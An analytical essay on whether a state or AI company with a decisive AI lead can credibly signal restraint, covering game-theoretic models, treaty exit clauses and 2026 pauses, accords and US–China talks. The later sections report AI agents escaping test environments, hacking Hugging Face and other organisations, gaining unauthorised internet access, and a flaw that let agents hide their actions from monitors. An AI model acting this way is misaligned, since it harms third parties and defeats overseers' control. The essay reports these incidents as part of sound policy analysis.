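Suppose instead that the penalty falls only on a leader that uses its advantage. If the penalty is 110 and certain, an aggressive leader gets −10 if it breaks its word and 0 if it keeps it. Keeping its word is also better than war, so both kinds of leader will accept the penalty and then keep their word. The rival no longer needs to know which kind it faces, even though the offer does not reveal this.

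In the earlier example of a treaty not to seize a port, a high enough penalty made the predatory state refuse to sign, but it could still take the port. Patell and Guest's model makes the strong assumption that a leader that refuses to give a signal faces an attack that is sure to end its lead. If the attack had only a 70 per cent chance of success, an aggressive leader that refused could expect 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, more than the 0 it would get by accepting the penalty and behaving. It would refuse and so reveal itself, while a restrained leader would still accept. Sunk costs would still fail to distinguish the two, because trust would be worth 90 to the aggressive leader and 20 to the restrained one.

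Patell and Guest find another way a penalty could distinguish the two kinds of leader. An aggressive leader may fear leaving its advantage unused, because a rival could then catch up. If it counts leaving the advantage unused as a loss of 30, it would rather fight now and lose 20 than accept a penalty of more than 120.

### Penalties may shrink and intentions may change

The penalty has to exceed 100 when the leader decides whether to use its advantage, which may be years after it made the promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A sum that would hurt the United States today might be trivial if AI had made its economy ten times larger. The prize may also grow in that time, and the states that were supposed to impose the penalty may no longer be able to.

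They also describe a type shift problem. Signalling models usually assume that a restrained state stays restrained, but elections bring in new leaders, and sitting leaders may change their minds as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held this kind of power, so rivals have no record to judge by and may assume the worst.

Let *p* be the probability that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. If war costs the rival *c* and being overpowered costs it *V*, the rival should hold back only if

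*p* ≤ *c* / *V*.

If the rival would lose 20 from war and 200 from being overpowered, it can accept at most a 10 per cent risk of being overpowered. The next American presidential election alone might create a larger risk.

Patell and Guest present the type shift problem as a threat to the penalty solution as well. But by their payoffs, a penalty above 100 would also stop a leader that had turned aggressive, unless it had come to value dominance at more than the penalty. The power shift problem, however, makes a large enough penalty hard to find. The type shift problem mainly undermines reassurance that rests on the leader's character, such as Patell and Guest's suggestion that presidents appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty.

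### Who could enforce the promise afterwards?

If the United States publicly promised restraint, American voters and foreign governments would have to punish a breach. Voters may not want to punish a president who made the country stronger by breaking a promise to an adversary. Foreign governments usually punish a state in their later dealings with it, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think a president would still have some reason to keep the promise, since he or she might prefer leading an admired country to leading a hated one, but they doubt that it would be enough.

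Congress is a more promising enforcer because it would not automatically weaken along with foreign states. Patell and Guest suggest a law requiring the president to consult it before a first strike (a surprise attack designed to prevent retaliation). The law's wording would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Presidents can also limit or delay what they tell Congress about covert operations.

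Officials might also try to get round such a law. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. These were only exercises, but they suggest that domestic checks may be weakest when officials think a lead matters most.

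*Chips held abroad.* The leading state could hand valuable assets to a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. If the third party had to return them on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest putting many AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely while the promise held, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke it.

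The host could be weaker than the United States, because it would only need time to destroy the chips. An aggressive leader would therefore have to attack the host and its main target at once. A bigger difficulty is that the penalty may be too small. The leader could build more chips at home, and if its AI had already designed the weapons it wanted, it might not mind losing the ones abroad. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, though it seems very unlikely that a government would give up world dominance to recover artefacts.

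Limits built into AI systems would prevent the leader from using its advantage. Developers already write model specifications, which describe how they want an AI system to behave. The United States could have them add respect for other countries' sovereignty and train its systems to refuse requests that violated it. Nobody would have to punish the leader later, but rivals would have to be sure beforehand that the limits were real.

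At present, the United States could not make a credible offer to build only AI systems that refuse to design weapons. Training does not reliably make AI systems refuse what their developers want them to refuse, and anyone with access to a system's internal parameters can often undo the training cheaply. Rivals would also have to know that the United States had no secret systems without the limit, which might require them to track much of the country's computing power. An AI system that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that helped people design them, or help build a successor without the limit.

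A limit that every later system inherited would deal with this last problem, but it would interfere with developers' ability to change a system's goals if something goes wrong. Someone could also use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

A leading state could offer to build limits into its weapons. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can be used only for defence. If a weapon could fire only after an enemy attack, its owner could not use it to strike first. To restrain the leader, such weapons would have to make up most of its arsenal, and the leader would have to be unable to trigger them by faking an attack. A device that disabled a missile when it entered a rival's airspace would be simpler, since it would only have to detect the missile's location. But the missile would then be useless for retaliation too, so even a restrained leader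 might refuse the device if it relied on nuclear deterrence.

*Automatic penalties.* A mechanism could shut down some of the leader's key assets if it detected a first strike, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions with its veto, whereas in Nicaragua's case the United States used its veto to block enforcement. But only the decision was automatic, because governments still had to apply the sanctions. When the sanctions returned in September 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise them.

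A physical switch would not depend on other governments' willingness to act, but it would be dangerous if it were triggered by mistake. A rival could fake evidence of an American first strike and disarm the United States without a fight. An override would reduce that risk, but an aggressive leader could use it to escape the penalty.

The remedies that depend least on other states' strength therefore depend most on technology that nobody has built. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to the more drastic remedies today, and they are not sure it should. The United States would also have to put them in place before it gained its advantage. As with the Baruch Plan, an offer to give something up later would be weak evidence that the leading state would do so.

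### Signals that an aggressive leader would also send

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the theory of costly signals to AI. It sorts possible signals into Quek's four types. Its examples include public commitments to test AI models, licensing requirements, accounting for chip use in data centres, and investment in models that are easier to interpret. It focuses mainly on misperception, because governments that misread each other's intentions may drift into a conflict that neither wants.

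Such signals may help with that problem, since they suggest that a government or company takes accidents seriously. They are much weaker evidence of whether it seeks to dominate others, because an aggressive leader also wants models it has tested and can understand. Accounting for chips is more useful because it could make a large project harder to hide, but it would not stop a leader from using an advantage that everyone could see.

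Patell and Guest explain that better information could prevent a war if a leader really is restrained and its rivals merely doubt it. But if the leader will have good reason to break its word later, its rivals could know everything about its present intentions and still be right to fear it.

Three other papers from 2026 deal with the same danger but rely less on binding the leading state. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, responds to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states should deter attempts at AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and back this up with better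 intelligence, continued investment and defences against AI-enabled attacks.

Mazarr admits that promises alone would not remove the fear. They would also be easy to make for whichever country was ahead, since it would have the least reason to attack. He also suggests that the United States show restraint in using each new capability as it arrives, which would be more informative. This resembles Kydd's idea of building trust in steps. An impatient aggressive leader might give itself away early, but a patient one would behave well until its advantage was decisive.

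*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Its rivals could follow the same advice. If their defences reduced the value of the leader's advantage from 100 to 40, a penalty of 50 would be enough to deter the leader from using it.

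CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, argues for restraint in the sense of taking on fewer military commitments and concentrating on the American economy. Lonergan and Jensen favor this partly because they do not see China's pursuit of AI as a threat to American survival. They do not propose any way to bind the United States if it gains a decisive advantage. They expect AI to let the country replace soldiers with machines and cut its forces without losing combat power. If so, troop withdrawals would become cheap restraint and should not reassure rivals much.

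### How much reassurance would be enough?

The model is harsh because it assumes the rival knows that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest stress that real governments would be much less certain. Suppose a rival puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 50 per cent, the chance that the United States would get it at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would use it to destroy the rival at 50 per cent. The overall risk is then 15 per cent, above the 10 per cent the rival could accept in the earlier example. If imperfect measures cut the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way to 30 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 9 per cent, and the rival should hold back.

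This is a good reason not to dismiss weak measures. A rival that expects war to be catastrophic can also accept a higher risk before it attacks. But the reassurance may fade as the advantage approaches. Once the rival is sure the United States will gain the advantage, only the last figure matters, and 30 per cent is far too high.

The advantage may also be temporary. If China expected to catch up in three years, American restraint would only need to last that long, and a forfeit that expired afterward could be enough. But a leader that expects to lose its advantage soon has more reason to use it while it can.

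A decisive AI lead may also never come. Mazarr expects very capable AI to arrive gradually and at different times in different fields, with no single moment when a state could become dominant. Fearon makes a stronger argument in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks even very powerful AI is unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming strike would have to destroy or disable every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden weapon at once, nobody could test it in advance, and the defender could add decoys. Even a near-perfect missile defence would not stop bombs that an enemy had smuggled in.

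If Fearon is right, even an enormous lead in AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. His argument about conquest is persuasive, but war may still break out. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same volume, emphasises that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may attack.

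Most countries also have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AI could make armies better at taking territory from them. Unless they have a nuclear-armed protector, these countries also can't threaten the preventive war that makes restraint worthwhile in Patell and Guest's model, so an AI leader would have much less reason to offer them anything. They resemble the weaker states in Ikenberry's account of 1945, except that the leader might need less from them.

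### Leaving an agreement on AI

Several states could limit AI together before any of them gained a decisive advantage, rather than rely on one state's promise. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap the computing power used to train an AI model, and examines how the agreement should end. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaking it and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But by Patell and Guest's reasoning, a leading state would care less about its reputation as its power grew.

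Finke surveyed the exit terms of several earlier agreements, including nuclear, naval and environmental treaties. The terms mostly cover withdrawal by a single member. None set out conditions under which members would declare the agreement's purpose achieved and end it for everyone. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, allowed either side to withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea invoked a similar clause when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and it did not return, although other governments disputed its right to leave.

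The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, about a decade after the collapse of the Soviet Union, the rival that had made the treaty worth keeping. The treaty had restricted American missile defences for thirty years. President George W. Bush said that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. This is only one case, but it is what the power shift problem would lead us to expect.

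Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out when members could safely relax the cap. If members could not agree on the organisation's proposals, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any member could withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members could therefore leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out.

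One reason to allow withdrawal is that states may refuse to join an agreement they can't leave, or may cheat instead. But if the departing state decides which events are extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal, an aggressive leading state can avoid the penalty for cheating by leaving legally. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If a lead of that size survived the cap, four months' notice would be too short for China to catch up but long enough for it to consider an attack.

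## What AI companies and governments have given up so far

No government has signed an agreement like the one Finke proposes. But Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, slowed some of their work in 2026, giving up some weeks of training and at least one planned product launch. The US government made a few promises about AI but has given up almost nothing that outsiders can identify. Readers can use the five questions about a promise of restraint to judge how much either record should reassure anyone.

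### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous AI models. The company promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. The promise looked demanding because Anthropic was competing with much richer companies and might never have caught up if it had paused while they continued.

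However, Anthropic itself judged whether the promise applied, and it could change the rules. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model it placed under its stricter security rules, it narrowed those rules so that they no longer covered theft of the model by certain insiders. As far as is publicly known, it never paused training because of the promise.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the promise. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic promised instead to publish safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks.

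Anthropic's promise to pause lasted while it required little, and the company removed it when stronger competition had made a pause a greater sacrifice. A hegemon would behave in much the same way if the cheap-restraint critique is right. If rewriting a rule before it applies counts as non-compliance for a hegemon, it should for a company too. Dropping the promise brought Anthropic some bad publicity, but there is little sign that customers minded. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

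The change is weaker evidence about Anthropic's intentions. Like Yoder's moderate states, a careful company may refuse a concession that would leave it vulnerable. If it stops and a careless rival takes the lead, it may lose its business without making anyone safer. But people who relied on the promise can no longer do so, whatever Anthropic's reasons were.

The narrower promise applies when a company is well ahead, which is when others have most reason to fear it. Such a promise from an AI leader could be valuable if someone else decided who was ahead and by how much, but under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic decides this itself.

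OpenAI's rules leave it similar freedom. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not only at release, for models that reach the level of danger the company calls Critical. An internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Like the escape clauses in the postwar trade rules, this provision frees the company from a requirement when following it would hurt the company most.

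### OpenAI stops training twice

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment. They hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and four services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal.

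On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued, as did other research and work on products for customers.

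The second pause was shorter but covered more. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training and internal use had resumed on 1 October.

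OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cited the model as one the company was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That wording suggests a delay rather than a decision never to release it.

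These were real interruptions, and they are some evidence that OpenAI followed its rules even when doing so disrupted its work. The framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and when Astra seemed to be one, OpenAI paused many of the tasks that used it until they met a stricter security standard. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework at the same time, so the rules it followed in August may not apply next time.

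### How much did the pauses cost?

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no dollar figure. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the American lead over China is about seven months, as Finke estimates, 25 days is roughly an eighth of it. The United States as a whole gave up much less of its lead, because OpenAI's American competitors did not pause.

The delay to OpenAI's main product also seems to have been short. The company let its largest training run go ahead from 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, sixteen days after it announced the first pause. GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, was at least eighteen days late when the November post appeared.

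The lost revenue is unknown, but a rough estimate is possible. Axios reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised that by 5 per cent, which is only a guess, each month of delay would cost OpenAI about $290 million, some of which it would recover later from customers who waited. A model that won many customers from competitors would be worth far more.

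Some of the new safeguards will keep costing money after training resumes. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models while they use tools, such as software that runs code, and estimates that this increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20 per cent. In Quek's terms, the monitoring is an installment cost, whereas the pauses were sunk costs. Over several years the monitoring may prove the larger sacrifice, though outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company kept it up.

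OpenAI also now trains its most capable models without access to the live internet. This may not be much of a sacrifice. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and most testing, and has built a stock of saved web pages for its models to use instead. OpenAI plans to restore wider access once its safeguards have improved enough, but it hasn't explained how much improvement that would require.

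### Would a reckless company have paused too?

Even a company with worse intentions than OpenAI's would have had several reasons to pause.

Most obviously, OpenAI had a security failure to repair. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company says its agents had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Even a company that cared only about profit would want to stop that. When OpenAI later set teams of agents to attack its defences, they escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

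The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, reported in August that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September. Unlike an AI company, the institute has no customers or shares to consider, so its pause suggests that a competent organisation will stop for some weeks after an accident like this, whatever its other aims.

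Anthropic did something similar after finding that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. It announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By then it had already dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but it paused anyway, so a promise may have made little difference when the sacrifice was this size.

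OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to be careful. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. A news article on the website of Democratic congressman Ted Lieu's office links the company's tighter controls to calls for an AI Kill Switch Act. In September a senator opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of that month a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed a wider inquiry into several AI companies. A company that expects regulation may act first in the hope of milder rules.

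Selling shares could give OpenAI a reason either to hold back a risky model or to release it. On 29 September Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If another serious accident lowered that valuation by 1 per cent, existing shareholders would lose $14 billion on paper, nearly fifty times the $290 million in the calculation above. On those numbers, holding back a risky model pays for itself even if the chance of such an accident is only a few per cent. But investors might also value the company less if it fell behind, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how its leaders weighed these risks.

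Competitors kept launching products during OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after it began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended. These launches made the pause more expensive for OpenAI, and a reckless company would have found it harder to continue.

For that reason, the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is probably more informative than the pauses. No law required it, and OpenAI could have released the model with a warning. But a company that cared about safety only for the sake of profit might have made the same choice, because customers would be angry if a model they had paid for broke into systems it wasn't supposed to touch. None of these decisions involved giving up a capability that works well and that its owner badly wants to use.

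*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also moved resources towards safety work. If this lasts, it could be a better sign than a pause, because a company that only wanted to repair a leak would move the resources back afterwards. It is unknown how much OpenAI moved, or for how long.

### Letting outsiders in

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

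Evaluators could make a company's other promises easier to check. Outsiders now mostly have to take OpenAI's word for what it paused and when. A resident evaluator could see whether a training run had stopped, whether staff had switched off the monitoring, and whether managers had overruled a warning.

Admitting evaluators should also be harder for a reckless company than for a careful one. A careful company would lose some staff time and risk leaks of its secrets, while a reckless one would lose the ability to cut corners unnoticed. That difference would make admitting evaluators a separating signal, unlike a pause after an accident.

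How much a company gives up by admitting evaluators depends on what they can do. Even a reckless company could admit them if it chose them, decided what they saw, approved what they published and could dismiss them at short notice. It is not known how Anthropic and OpenAI have settled these points, or how many evaluators have started work.

A pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026 suggests that outside access is useful, but that a single review is worth less than a right to return. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the company's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards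 on its production systems, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified this.

The second of Amodei's steps, slowing the whole industry, has advanced less. In its paper on cyber defence, OpenAI supports joint action by companies, together with government measures that would change their incentives and help with monitoring. It says it will publish concrete proposals on pacing soon, but it has not yet done so.

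### An accord that only the companies have to keep

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

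The accord extends a milder form of outside scrutiny to companies that had not joined Anthropic and OpenAI's pledge. Meta signed despite Zuckerberg's doubts about a slowdown. But the accord is voluntary and does not create a common auditor or a standard way of testing. The companies will meet to develop standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text, which allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

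The accord is weaker evidence about the US government, because all four duties fall on the companies. The president signed it, but it does not limit how his government may use AI, rule out any military uses or restrict how fast the country may develop the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

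Even a government that planned to use AI to dominate other countries would have had no reason to refuse the accord, since it too would want models that don't hack systems by accident. A company that breaks the accord also risks little more than embarrassment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". It is unknown whether any company has changed its conduct because of the accord.

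### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

Four days before the accord, after a Washington summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents. Chinese state media had described the talks beforehand as candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Beijing then called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

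Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The next meeting was due by November. That month the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to exchange ideas about testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Neither country is publicly known to have used the channel.

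A warning channel could be very useful. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company by accident, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war. But the channel doesn't restrain either state. A state that intended to dominate the other would want to avoid an accidental war as much as any other state would, so agreeing to the channel is sensible but is very weak evidence of a state's intentions.

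Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on a more substantial point: humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side included the agreement in a written statement. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry reported that Xi called for keeping AI under human control, but the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons,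 the White House included the agreement in its published summary of the meeting.

The promise could put a military at a disadvantage in wartime. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents can. A commander who has to wait for a person to approve each step loses some of that speed. Liao also warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may accept whatever the machine recommends. In that case, a human would still be involved on paper, but the rule would not slow the military down.

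The rule would hardly hinder a state that meant to use a decisive advantage against its rivals, because its president could order the attack in person. The agreement is aimed only at wars that a machine starts by mistake. Neither government has proposed a way to verify it, and verification would be hard, since a person pressing a button looks the same from outside as a machine acting alone.

The United States has shown no willingness to give up its lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese users rent remotely. Washington still licenses sales of one less advanced chip, Nvidia's H200, but Bessent said China had ordered few of them. He also called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States could still promise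 not to threaten China's survival while doing all this, but in practice these policies increase the power that such a promise would have to restrain.

Trump has repeatedly rejected a slowdown. In September he said the country was not going to put on the brakes. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation and "anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he also called for care. Such remarks are easy to make and may be partly a bargaining position. They could still make it slightly harder for him to accept a limit later, because supporters and companies that have heard him reject limits for months may object.

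That position may not outlast him, and it could change as early as the next Congress. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, that their disputes over chips were unresolved, and that their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

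### The commitments compared

The table gives the position at the end of November 2026. "Unknown" means that no public information settles the point.

| Promise or decision | Given up so far | What rivals did | Who can check it | Cost of leaving | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall short (2023 to February 2026) | No known pause under the promise | Kept training | Mainly Anthropic | Bad publicity | No clear test before Anthropic removed it |
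| OpenAI: two training pauses | 25 days of some advanced training; cost in dollars unknown | Kept launching models, though Anthropic paused some work too | Mainly OpenAI | None, as both have ended | Yes, after its own accidents |
| OpenAI: holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | An October launch; lost revenue unknown | Kept launching models | Mainly OpenAI | Probably little, since OpenAI sets the release date | Still under way in November |
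| Anthropic and OpenAI: evaluators working inside | Some secrecy; amount unknown | Four other companies accepted outside audits under the White House accord | The evaluators, on unknown terms | Unknown | Unknown |
| US government: White House accord | Nothing, as the duties fall on companies | No Chinese company signed | Each company's own auditor | Embarrassment | Unknown |
| US and China: dialogue and warning channel | Officials' time | China joined on similar terms | Each government | Little | No known use |
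| US and China: humans in major military decisions | Possibly some speed in war; amount unknown | China backs human control but has published no specific terms | No agreed method | Probably little, without a written text | No known test |

### From companies to governments

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of how the United States would behave with a large lead in AI. When one company pauses, its American competitors carry on and the country's lead hardly changes. A government that paused the whole industry would give up part of that lead, and perhaps part of its military primacy, which a company never has to consider.

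Companies are also much easier to punish than states. OpenAI can face lawsuits, investigations, and pressure from investors and from customers who can quickly switch to Anthropic. All of these pressures come from institutions stronger than the company or from people who can do without it. Because of the power shift problem, a state with a growing lead would face fewer and fewer such pressures from abroad. If OpenAI behaved well because others could punish it, its behaviour is weak evidence of how such a state would act.

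A government that offered to limit what its AI systems may do would need to monitor them and let outsiders check. The companies' experience does help with the technical side of this. OpenAI's estimate of 20 per cent is a first indication of the resources monitoring would take, and the METR and Redwood review shows that outsiders can find faults the company had missed. Neither is evidence of whether a government would commit those resources or admit foreign inspectors.

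A company's promise may not bind the government that buys its products either. In February 2026 the Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, demanded the right to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, three days after Anthropic's weaker policy on pausing took effect, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a risk to military supply chains.

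This refusal is probably the best evidence of costly restraint among Anthropic's actions in 2026. The contract was small compared with the company's revenue, but the label threatened its business with every company that supplies the armed forces. A company that cared only about sales would have been more likely to give in, although Anthropic may also have expected to gain customers and staff who admired its stand.

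The Pentagon said at the time that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. By its own account, the two limits would have ruled out only things it did not plan to do. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier hold it to those limits. Nine months later, Bessent presented human involvement in military decisions as one of the main achievements of the Shenzhen meeting, in a form that nobody could hold the United States to.
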